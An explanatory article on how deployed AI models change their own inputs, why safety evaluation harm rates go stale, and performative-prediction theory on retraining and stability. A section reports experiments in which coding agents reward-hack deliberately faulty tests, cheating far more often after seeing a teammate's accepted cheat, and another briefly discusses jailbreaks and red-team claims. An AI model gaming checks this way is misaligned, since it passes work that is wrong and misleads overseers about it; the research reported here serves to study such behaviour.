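# How Deployed AI Models Change Their Own Inputs, and When Safety Evaluations Must Be Repeated

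## What a safety evaluation measures and how its result can expire

A safety evaluation tests how often, or how easily, an AI model produces harmful output. Evaluators assemble a set of inputs (questions, conversations or tasks) and run the model on them. A grader (a person or another model) then labels each response as harmful or not. Developers publish the results when they release the model, usually in a document called a system card, and customers and regulators may rely on them for months.

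After release, the model receives inputs that its evaluators did not choose. Users bring it more of the work they find it does well, and attackers reword the requests it blocks. A rate measured on requests from the spring may therefore not hold for requests from the following autumn, even if the model hasn't changed. How long the result stays usable depends on how fast the inputs change and whether they shift towards requests that the model handles badly.

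### Harm rate and staleness error

An input distribution, P, describes how often each kind of request or context reaches a model during some period. The harm rate h(M, P) is the share of model M's responses that show a specified unwanted behaviour when its inputs come from P. An evaluation measures h(M, P₀), where P₀ is the distribution of the test inputs. Users at a later time t meet h(M, Pₜ). The staleness error is the difference between the two:

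staleness error = h(M, Pₜ) − h(M, P₀)

The model is the same in both terms. When the error is positive, the old result understates the present harm rate.

The running example is a chat model with a tested harm rate of 10 per 100,000 responses. This rate is realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured harm rates in samples of ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. For GPT-5.4, they found that 3.7 responses per 100,000 broke the rules on self-harm, 11.4 on non-violent wrongdoing, 13.7 on violence and 39.0 on hate.

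Suppose that 99% of the requests in the example are everyday ones, with a harm rate of 5 per 100,000, and 1% concern sensitive subjects, with a rate of 505 per 100,000. The overall rate is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 505 = 10 per 100,000. If the sensitive share grows to 3%, the overall rate doubles to 0.97 × 5 + 0.03 × 505 = 20. The staleness error is then 10 per 100,000, even though the harm rate for each kind of request is unchanged. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act in the physical world, gives a similar example. A system has success rates of 98%, 95%, 86% and 94% on four kinds of task, and its overall success rate drops from 96.2% to 94.25% when only the mix of tasks changes.

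That work measures a change in the mix of inputs as half the sum of the absolute changes in each share. By this measure, the inputs in the running example changed by only 2%. A 30% shift between two kinds of everyday request with equal harm rates would have left the overall harm rate at 10. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that the distance between two distributions has no fixed relationship to the risk, and that a change confined to rare but serious cases can matter even when average performance holds steady.

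In many published evaluations, the staleness error is nonzero from the start. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations that OpenAI chose because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test is useful for comparing models, but its harm rate differs from the deployed rate even on the first day. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public sets of adversarial prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based similarity scale, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the benchmarks may be more similar to real attacks. Kaur also argues on logical grounds that a test with no harmful responses puts no upper limit on the deployed harm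 rate unless some assumption links the test and deployment distributions, because all the harm could come from requests that the test almost never includes. In the running example, the evaluators drew their test inputs at random from real conversations at the time of release, so the staleness error begins at or near zero.

Chance is a separate source of error. At the running example's true rate of 1 in 10,000, Kaur calculates that a test of 520 prompts finds no harm 94.9% of the time, and a test of 10,000 finds none 36.8% of the time. Two runs can therefore give different results even when nothing has changed. Staleness error is a difference between true rates, which evaluators can only estimate.

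Few studies have directly measured how much a model's harm rate changes when its conversations change. In the closest test, Williams and colleagues used the same set-up to have GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period and from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Across 20 categories of misbehaviour, the largest gap between the two harm rates was about 2.5-fold. In the running example, a gap of that size would put the current rate at 25 or 4 per 100,000, depending on its direction. The researchers caution that their results do not show how much rates would change after a large change in what a model can do, such as access to new tools.

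### Other changes that look the same

A reported harm rate depends on the inputs, the served model, the grader and the standard of what counts as harm. Staleness error covers only changes in the inputs, but a change in any of the other three can also raise or lower the reported rate.

A provider can change a deployed model without renaming it. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5 from August, with an updated one. On a test about self-harm, 87.4% of the August version's responses stayed within policy, compared with 93.3% of the October version's, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Smaller adjustments matter too, such as edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, harm rates varied more within the life of one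 model than between one model and the next. They could not attribute this to the inputs, because OpenAI had updated system prompts and made other changes during the same weeks. Models whose weights keep updating while they serve users are a different case. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that the model evaluators tested then no longer exists.

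The grader is often a model as well, and its supplier can update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the grader of a fixed set of human-labeled items. The new version gave slightly higher scores, as it did in a second subject area. A team watching only the average score would have concluded that its product had improved.

Two graders can also disagree widely on identical text. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight graders on the same responses to attacks. Of 520 responses from the model Llama-3, the HarmBench classifier labeled 1.9% as harmful, OpenAI's moderation tool labeled 7.7%, and a human annotator, one of the researchers, labeled 5.0%. Most of the harmful responses that the HarmBench classifier missed were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news, where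 it seems to apply a different standard of harm. The moderation tool flagged 34 responses that the annotator did not count, and 32 of these were flagged by mistake, because they were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. A developer that switched from the HarmBench classifier to the moderation tool would measure a harm rate about four times as high on the same responses.

The standard of harm changes when a developer decides to count something new as harm. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its routine safety tests. It then tested the August model on deliberately difficult conversations and reported that only 50.7% of the model's responses were acceptable on emotional reliance and 27.3% on mental health. No such figures existed when the August model launched. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses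 in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that OpenAI's estimates of how common such conversations are could change materially as its definitions, measurement methods and users' behaviour change, which are three of the four causes.

Updating a test to keep it current creates the same difficulty. In its 2026 system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported updating its tests of longer conversations to match new threats and attacker behaviour. A new test set measures current risk better, but its score isn't directly comparable with last year's. To isolate the effect of the inputs, evaluators have to run the same model on the old and new inputs, with the same grader and standard.

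### Endogenous and exogenous drift

A change in inputs is exogenous drift if it would have happened whatever model the developer had deployed, and endogenous drift if the deployed model caused it. In the running example, the share of sensitive requests might rise from 1% to 3% because a flu epidemic has people asking about medicines, which is exogenous drift. The drift would be endogenous if the share rose by the same amount because word spread that this model gives clear answers about doses, and people who used to ask a pharmacist began asking the model. The requests may look identical in the logs, and the staleness error is 10 per 100,000 in both cases.

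The epidemic will pass, and it would have affected a rival model's inputs in much the same way. The model's reputation, however, may keep growing, and a replacement model will develop its own reputation, so inputs recorded before the replacement predict its inputs less well than they would if the epidemic were the only cause. The theory of performative prediction, which studies models that change their own input data, represents the dependence of inputs on the model with a distribution map, a function D that assigns to each model the input distribution that its deployment produces.

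Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, make the same distinction but call the two kinds "performative" and "intrinsic" drift. They point out that ordinary drift detection methods cannot tell them apart, and that both can be present at once. Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, uses "exogenous" and "endogenous" differently, to describe where in a causal model a change begins, whether or not a deployed model caused it.

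The worry that publishing a measurement can make it inaccurate is much older than chat models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it was meant to predict. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good once people treat it as a target. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, illustrate it with a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. They add that a model can change its own inputs even when nobody is trying to game it. For example, when a navigation service recommends the fastest road, enough drivers may take it to slow traffic there.

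Robert Lucas made a related argument about economic policy in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. A statistical relationship estimated under one policy can break down when the government changes the policy, because people adjust their behaviour to the new one. For a safety evaluation, the "policy" is the model together with its safeguards. Conversations recorded under an old safety filter (a classifier that blocks or flags harmful requests or responses) show how people behaved towards that filter, and they may have reason to behave differently towards a new one. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) makes the statistical point that once users adapt to a chat model, the model is part of the process that generates its data.

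Machine learning researchers call this problem concept drift, a change over time in the process that produces a model's data. *Learning Parameter Distributions to Detect Concept Drift in Data Streams* (2020) calls a change in the inputs "virtual" drift, as opposed to a change in the correct answer for a given input. Staleness error comes from virtual drift, since the standard of harm stays fixed. Spam filtering is a familiar adversarial example. Senders reword messages that the filter blocks, so wording it detects becomes rarer and wording it misses becomes more common. A test on last year's spam then overstates how well the filter works now.

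### Average and worst-case claims

Evaluation results support two kinds of safety claim. One kind, an average claim, gives a frequency, such as "this happens in 10 of every 100,000 responses". The frequency depends on the mix of requests, so the claim fails if that mix changes enough, which often happens gradually. Testing the model on a fresh sample of current inputs is enough to update the frequency.

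A worst-case claim is about the most that someone could get out of the model, such as "no attacker with this budget gets through" or "the model cannot do this task". It does not depend on how common the dangerous request is. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra this way against automated attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation. When an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them. Anthropic made a more cautious claim for Fable 5.1 in 2026, writing that it had not found evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its training to refuse.

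One person with a better method can make a worst-case claim false. Suppose the model in the running example gives ten million responses a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. An attacker finds a new jailbreak and uses it successfully 50 times. The harm rate rises from 10 to 10.5 per 100,000, a difference that chance alone could produce, so the claim about the average rate is still a fair description. But the claim that no such attacker succeeds is now false. The epidemic has the opposite effect because it doubles the average rate without making any attacker more capable.

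The two claims also rest on different evidence. Kaur shows that a clean result on ordinary test prompts, however many the evaluators use, is almost no evidence that no method could get a given output from a model, because a capable model would very probably pass too. One reproduced success is strong evidence that the model is capable. If the procedure gives false positives 1% of the time, the success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100. A skilled search that fails is also informative. In an illustration of Kaur's, a team of testers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, so one failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. But the 90% applies only to the methods the testers had at the time. Once attackers have better methods, the testers' earlier failure is much weaker evidence about what attackers can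 do.

An average claim can be true at release and become false later. When a worst-case claim fails, it is often because somebody has found a weakness that was in the model from the start. Developers can therefore date the claim and state its terms, for instance "testers with 200 hours, using the methods known in September 2026, found no way through". That statement stays true, and readers can ask how far methods have advanced since. Routine sampling is a poor way to learn whether an attacker has found a way through. A random sample of 100,000 of the month's ten million responses would more likely than not contain none of the attacker's 50.

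## How ordinary users and other AI agents change a model's inputs

Users change what they type as they learn what a model can do, though most are not trying to get around its safeguards. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) measured this change by randomly assigning people to different image models and comparing the prompts they wrote.

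In December 2023, 1,893 participants each tried to copy a target picture by describing it to an image model. Each used one of three systems, without knowing which: DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with the language model GPT-4 rewriting every prompt without their knowledge. They had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and those whose best picture ranked in the top 20% earned an $8 bonus on top of their $4 fee. The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and averaging their similarity to the target, as measured by a neural network that places similar images close together.

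DALL-E 3's users came closer to the target than DALL-E 2's users did, by 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and the gap in length widened over successive attempts, although nobody had told them that the newer model could make use of more detail.

To find out how much of the gain came from the prompts, the researchers ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. These scored 0.0084 higher than they had on DALL-E 2, or 51% of the total gain. Prompts by DALL-E 3's own users scored a further 0.0079 higher, about 48% of the gain. The researchers estimated the two parts separately, so they do not add up to exactly 100%. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 did no better on DALL-E 2 than the original DALL-E 2 prompts had. An evaluator who tested DALL-E 3 only on its predecessor's prompts would have missed about half of the improvement.

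A second experiment, in the summer of 2025, gave 1,857 people the same three systems and asked them to design a logo for an invented organisation. As in the copying task, DALL-E 3's users wrote prompts about 25% longer, but the change in prompts contributed far less to the result. It accounted for 7% of the gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the model accounted for the other 93%. A visible change in how people write prompts is therefore weak evidence that an old test result no longer holds.

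In the copying task, GPT-4's hidden rewriting of prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage by adding details that the participants did not want. When a provider rewrites prompts, an evaluation needs logs of the prompts the model received, not just the ones users typed.

Both experiments measured picture quality, not harm. The models date from 2023 or earlier and, unlike a chat model mid-conversation, kept no memory of previous prompts. The 51% should not be applied to harm rates, but the experiments do show that adaptation can begin within a single session.

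### Training on old prompts and testing on new ones

Over months, both a model's users and their habits change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied both kinds of change in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their data.

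A method called LENS fine-tunes a small open model on one set of WildChat prompts and answers, then tests it on prompts from a later period, a different group of users or a different region. The study covered 192 such pairings and 81 trained models, built from three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model was compared with an "oracle" that had the same base and the same amount of training, but whose training data matched the test prompts. GPT-4o picked the better of the two answers or declared a tie. On average, the mismatched model lost 73% of these comparisons.

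The loss rate compares two models on one set of prompts, while the staleness error compares one model on two sets. A model could answer this year's prompts as well as last year's and still lose most comparisons to a rival trained on this year's prompts. The loss rate also doesn't measure harm, because GPT-4o judged which answer was more helpful. The researchers started with a version of WildChat that leaves out toxic conversations, so the prompts most likely to produce harm were largely absent.

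The 73% average also combines very different results:

| Difference between training and test prompts | Overlap of prompts (1 = identical) | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

When the training and test data came from different periods, the mismatched model lost only seven more comparisons per hundred than it won, though it tended to do worse as the time gap grew. It almost never won when the data came from different user groups or regions.

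The distance between the prompts cannot explain this difference, because prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike on the MAUVE overlap score than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate between groups was twice as high. The study design probably explains part of the difference. In the comparisons over time, the oracle learned from every period up to the test, including the early ones its opponent had learned from, so they shared much of their training data, whereas models trained for different user groups shared none. The results over time are the better guide to gradual drift in one service, while those for groups and regions are closer to what happens when a product opens to a new population, such as users in another country.

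Seegmiller and Preum did not try to estimate how much of the change over time the deployed models caused. In a small sample they read by hand, later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format, which is consistent with people learning what chat models can do. But in one of the later prompts, a user asks for a description to feed into Midjourney, a separate image generator, and people would have wanted such descriptions whichever chat model WildChat offered. New users also joined during the year. The logs include no comparison group that kept the same model while other users' models changed, so researchers cannot use them to separate these causes.

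### Changes in the mix of uses

Developers' usage reports cover far more people. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that writing had fallen from 36% to 24% of messages by mid-2025, while seeking information had risen from 14% to 24%. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that, over roughly the same period, messages unrelated to work rose from about half of the total in June 2024 to about 73% in July 2025.

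Non-work messages grew about eightfold and work messages more than threefold. Starting from equal numbers, eightfold and threefold growth would make non-work messages about 73% of the total. A model's average harm rate could change in such a year if newcomers asked for different things, even if every existing user carried on as before. More recently, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) described growth beyond early adopters, across age groups and countries.

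The mix of uses of a deployed model can change within months. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Work stayed at about 46%, so the mix changed by 7 percentage points (half the sum of the absolute changes). Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays, which is exogenous drift. It also points to a wave of casual users who signed up from around February. Their arrival is harder to classify because some may have come for reasons unrelated to the model and others because they had heard it was good.

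The day of the week or the time of year can by itself cause larger changes in use. In a later report, from June, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, about twice the change over those three months. Weekend users sought more emotional support, medical information and investment advice. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and dropped sharply on April 16. A team that drew its test inputs on a Tuesday and its comparison sample on a Saturday could easily mistake a weekend effect for drift. Sampling whole weeks avoids this, and comparing the same weeks of different years removes much of the seasonal effect.

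The most likely case of endogenous drift in these reports is in OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. After the company released a new image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026, the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8%. The release gave people a new reason to ask for pictures, but multimedia use had been climbing throughout the year, so the release may account for only part of the increase. An earlier Anthropic report, from September 2025, presents the same difficulty because eight months of changing use coincided with better models, new features and a broader user base.

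These reports classify conversations by purpose and do not give harm rates. A developer would need to know how much of the growth came from requests its model handles badly to use such figures in a safety case.

### Other agents' work as an input

When AI agents work in teams, one agent's output becomes part of another's input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests how this affects reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Its 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents, about 16,000 of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

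Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited workarounds and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Cheating included writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test. In the team experiments, agents could open a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

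Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents whose file showed a teammate's cheat being accepted, and 4% among those who saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

The label mattered, but some agents still cheated after seeing rejected cheats. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. One sentence in the instructions also had a large effect before any teammate had submitted anything. When single agents read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty file and no such sentence.

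With one accepted cheat in the file, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. How the models rank may depend on the setting, since Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

For an evaluator, what matters is how often such files occur in deployment. If q is the share of agents that see an accepted cheat, the rates from the team experiment give

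cheating rate = 0.94q + 0.04(1 − q)

The rate is 4.9% at q = 1% and 13% at q = 10%. When agents are tested alone, q is zero. In deployment, q depends on how often the agents themselves cheat. This is endogenous drift, and it can occur even if people don't change what they ask for.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors and one planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with the shared file, because after the first round the agents' own behavior, not random assignment, determined who had a cheating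 neighbor.

Seeing an accepted cheat had less effect on agents once they lost their context. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem, where the file was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

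Every task in these experiments was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so the percentages do not predict how often deployed agents cheat. The experiments do show that testing agents in isolation can miss most of the cheating, and Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during testing.

### Separating the model's own effect from outside causes

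Replaying old prompts works for harm rates as well as for picture quality. Call the old model M₁ and the new one M₂, and let D(M) be the inputs that arise when model M is deployed. The change in the harm rate after an upgrade then has two parts:

h(M₂, D(M₂)) − h(M₁, D(M₁)) = [h(M₂, D(M₁)) − h(M₁, D(M₁))] + [h(M₂, D(M₂)) − h(M₂, D(M₁))]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model while the inputs stay the same. The second is the effect of changing the inputs, and it equals the staleness error of a test that ran the new model on the old model's inputs.

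Suppose the predecessor of the chat model in the running example produced 14 harmful responses per 100,000. The new model produces 10 per 100,000 on the same inputs, but 20 on the inputs it receives some months later. The harm rate has risen by 6 overall, because the new model lowered it by 4 and the changed inputs raised it by 10. A developer that looked only at the overall increase would wrongly conclude that the new model was less safe on the same requests.

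A developer cannot tell from replay alone what changed the inputs. Jahani and colleagues could attribute the difference in prompts to the model because they assigned participants to groups at random and both groups wrote their prompts during the same week. If a developer compares this spring's prompts with last autumn's, the second bracket also includes the effects of holidays, news and epidemics.

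A staggered release removes most of that problem. The developer gives the new model to a random half of its users and leaves the other half on the old one for several weeks. Suppose that 1% of requests in both groups concern sensitive subjects at the start, and that eight weeks later the share is 1.6% among users of the old model and 3% among users of the new one. The season and the news affected both groups, so they account for roughly 0.6 percentage points of the increase among users of the new model, and the model itself accounts for the other 1.4. In the running example, each extra point adds 5 harmful responses per 100,000, so about 3 of the staleness error of 10 is exogenous and 7 is endogenous.

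This is fairly easy to measure, because the developer can count sensitive requests without waiting for rare harmful responses. With 10,000 conversations from each group, each from a different user, the 1.4-point difference has a standard error of about 0.2 points.

Randomly assigning users to the old or new model separates endogenous from exogenous drift only approximately. People assigned to the old model may keep adapting to it, and the calculation wrongly counts that change as exogenous. Word of mouth causes a larger error. If the new model's reputation attracts people with medical questions, random assignment sends half of them to the old model, where they also raise the share of sensitive inputs, so the comparison understates endogenous drift. Releasing the new model country by country would keep more of the reputation effect within the countries that have it, but countries differ in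 many other ways, and there are far fewer countries than users to compare.

Comparing new and long-standing users does not require delaying a release. Both groups experience the same season and news on any given date, so a difference between them must come from experience with the service or from the kind of people in each group. Anthropic made this comparison in February 2026. People who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. People who had been users for at least six months also had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same tasks, and about 4 when it also adjusted for country, model and type of use.

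That pattern fits people learning to use the model, but Anthropic gives two other explanations. Early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have left before anyone measured them. A developer can test both by tracking accounts from their first week and including those that later become inactive for the weeks they were active. If each account's requests stay much the same while the overall mix changes, the change comes from users joining and leaving. If requests change within accounts, the developer can compare accounts that started at different times. Changes in the same weeks would suggest an outside event, while changes after a similar amount of use would suggest learning.

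## Whether a model and its users reach a stable state

A model's effect on its own inputs may fade within weeks or continue for as long as people use it. If the effect fades, a developer can wait for the inputs to settle, test the model on them, and rely on the result until something else changes. If the effect continues, every test result starts to go out of date immediately.

Economists have studied a simple version of this problem. Morgenstern had argued that publishing an economic forecast would make it wrong. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that some forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Suppose a poll predicts a candidate's share of the vote and voters react to it. If a forecast of 0% leads to a result above 0%, and a forecast of 100%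 leads to a result below 100%, then some forecast in between must match the result it produces, and a pollster who publishes that forecast has no reason to revise it.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extended this idea to machine learning and founded the field of performative prediction. They asked when a model will stop changing if its developer keeps retraining it on data that the model itself has influenced.

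### Performative risk, stability and optimality

A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D assigns the data distribution D(θ) to the model with those parameters. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores how badly the model does on a data point z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z drawn from D(θ)

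If the loss is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, the performative risk of a model M is the harm rate h(M, D(M)). An evaluation before release can measure M only on inputs that arose under earlier models.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it brings about. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model brings about. A developer can check stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether this produces the same model. Checking optimality is much harder because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the developer would have to know how every alternative model performs on the data that it would bring about.

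Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a visible mark X, either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The actual chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the effect of the mark and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the toss.

Let μ and ε both be 0.2. If predictions had no influence on the coin, the best model would have θ = 0.20 and predict a 70% chance of heads when the mark is +1. Deploying that model raises the true chance to 74%, so its prediction is now too low. Each retraining sets the new θ to μ + ε times the old one, which gives 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496. These values approach 0.25, and each retraining reduces the remaining distance to a fifth. The stable point is therefore θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the predicted and true chances of heads are both 75%. The performative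 optimum is higher, at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads (X = +1) | Actual chance after deployment | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without influence | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, but they make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A developer who tested the optimal model on data gathered under the stable model would reject it, because its loss on that data is 0.194, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Replaying old inputs can rank two models in the wrong order for the same reason.

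### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the data do not react too strongly to the model. They measure the reaction with the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If two distributions are two piles of earth, it is the smallest amount of work (mass times distance) that turns one pile into the other. The distribution map has sensitivity ε if changing the parameters by some amount moves the data by at most ε times that amount:

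W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

In the coin example, changing θ by 0.05 changes the outcome of 1% of tosses.

The theorem also uses two properties of the loss, strong convexity and smoothness. Strong convexity, γ, is the loss's minimum upward curvature as the parameters change. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a small change in the data can move the best model. Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the model's distance from that point by at most εβ/γ.

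The proof starts with two models that differ by one unit. The data that result from deploying them differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their retraining losses differ by at most βε. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the two retrained models differ by at most βε/γ. If this is less than one, each round brings the models closer together, and repeated retraining leads to the same point from any starting model. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.2, which matches the sequence above.

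Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge no matter how weakly the data respond to the model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the loss is linear in θ, which ranges from −1 to 1, and the outcome is εθ. The loss is lowest at one end of that range, and moves to the other end when the slope changes sign. Each retraining reverses the sign, so θ jumps between 1 and −1 forever. They also give an example where retraining fails because the loss is not smooth, so a small change in the data can change the slope abruptly.

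Retraining can also fail if the sensitivity, ε, reaches γ/β. Suppose the outcome is 1 + εθ, where θ is the model's prediction, and the loss is squared error, so that γ/β is 1. Each retrained model predicts the outcome seen under the previous model. The predictions settle at 2 if ε is 0.5, but rise by 1 in every round if ε is 1.

If a small change in the model can cause a sudden jump in the data, there may be no stable point. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than ½, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0, because each prediction produces the opposite outcome. Such jumps are common where people act on a threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of Wisconsin schools, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below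 a cutoff, so students' actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. Safety filters also use thresholds. If many requests score close to the threshold, a small adjustment to the filter could lead many users at once to reword their next message.

Above the limit of γ/β, a stable point may still exist but can be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. This holds even with a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly to the model. A developer could try to get back below the limit by adding a penalty for large parameters, which makes the loss curve more sharply, but this can remove the meaningful equilibria, according to the paper.

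Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about such penalties. He assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. For example, the time people spend watching a video depends partly on its quality and partly on how prominently a platform displays it. If each prediction feeds back into the outcome with a strength of 3, plain retraining diverges. With a penalty of 5, each round of retraining halves the distance from the fixed point, because 3/(1 + 5) = 1/2. The resulting model ranks videos by quality but gets the scale of its predictions wrong, which the developer can correct if they know the strength of the feedback.

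Hardt also shows how to measure that strength from three successive models. In the coin example, retraining changes θ by 0.04 and then by 0.008. The ratio of the second change to the first, 0.2, is ε. A developer can therefore estimate the feedback long before retraining converges. The method works only if nothing else changes over the three rounds, because outside changes also affect the ratio.

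These theorems do not apply directly to a large chat model, because its loss is not convex in its parameters. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, write that an institution has no clear way to verify how sensitive its users are. They advise reading the theorems as conditional: if people do not react too strongly, ordinary retraining is sensible.

### Why a stable model may be unsafe

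Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. However, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that L can be so large that the bound is uninformative, and that a stable model can even have the highest performative risk of any model.

In their example, the data point is z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. Set β and γ to 1 and ε to 0.75, which is below the limit for convergence. Each retraining then multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ falls from 1 to 0.75 to 0.56 and approaches 0. The performative risk is −0.25θ², which rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and approaches 0, its maximum. Each retrained model is the best one for the data just collected, but deploying it changes the data in a way that raises the loss by more than retraining lowered it.

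Safety also poses a problem because the training loss usually measures something other than harm. Suppose the developer in the running example retrains the model to give answers that users find helpful. People bring it medical questions because it answers them clearly, and training on those conversations reinforces the same way of answering. The model could be stable while producing 20 harmful responses per 100,000. Stability would help the evaluator, since a model that retraining leaves unchanged gives users nothing new to react to, but a high harm rate could persist as easily as a low one.

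### A limit on the staleness error

The definition of sensitivity also implies a limit on how much a model change can alter the harm rate through its effect on the inputs. Perdomo and colleagues do not state this limit. The derivation below uses their definition and Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, a standard property of the earth mover's distance.

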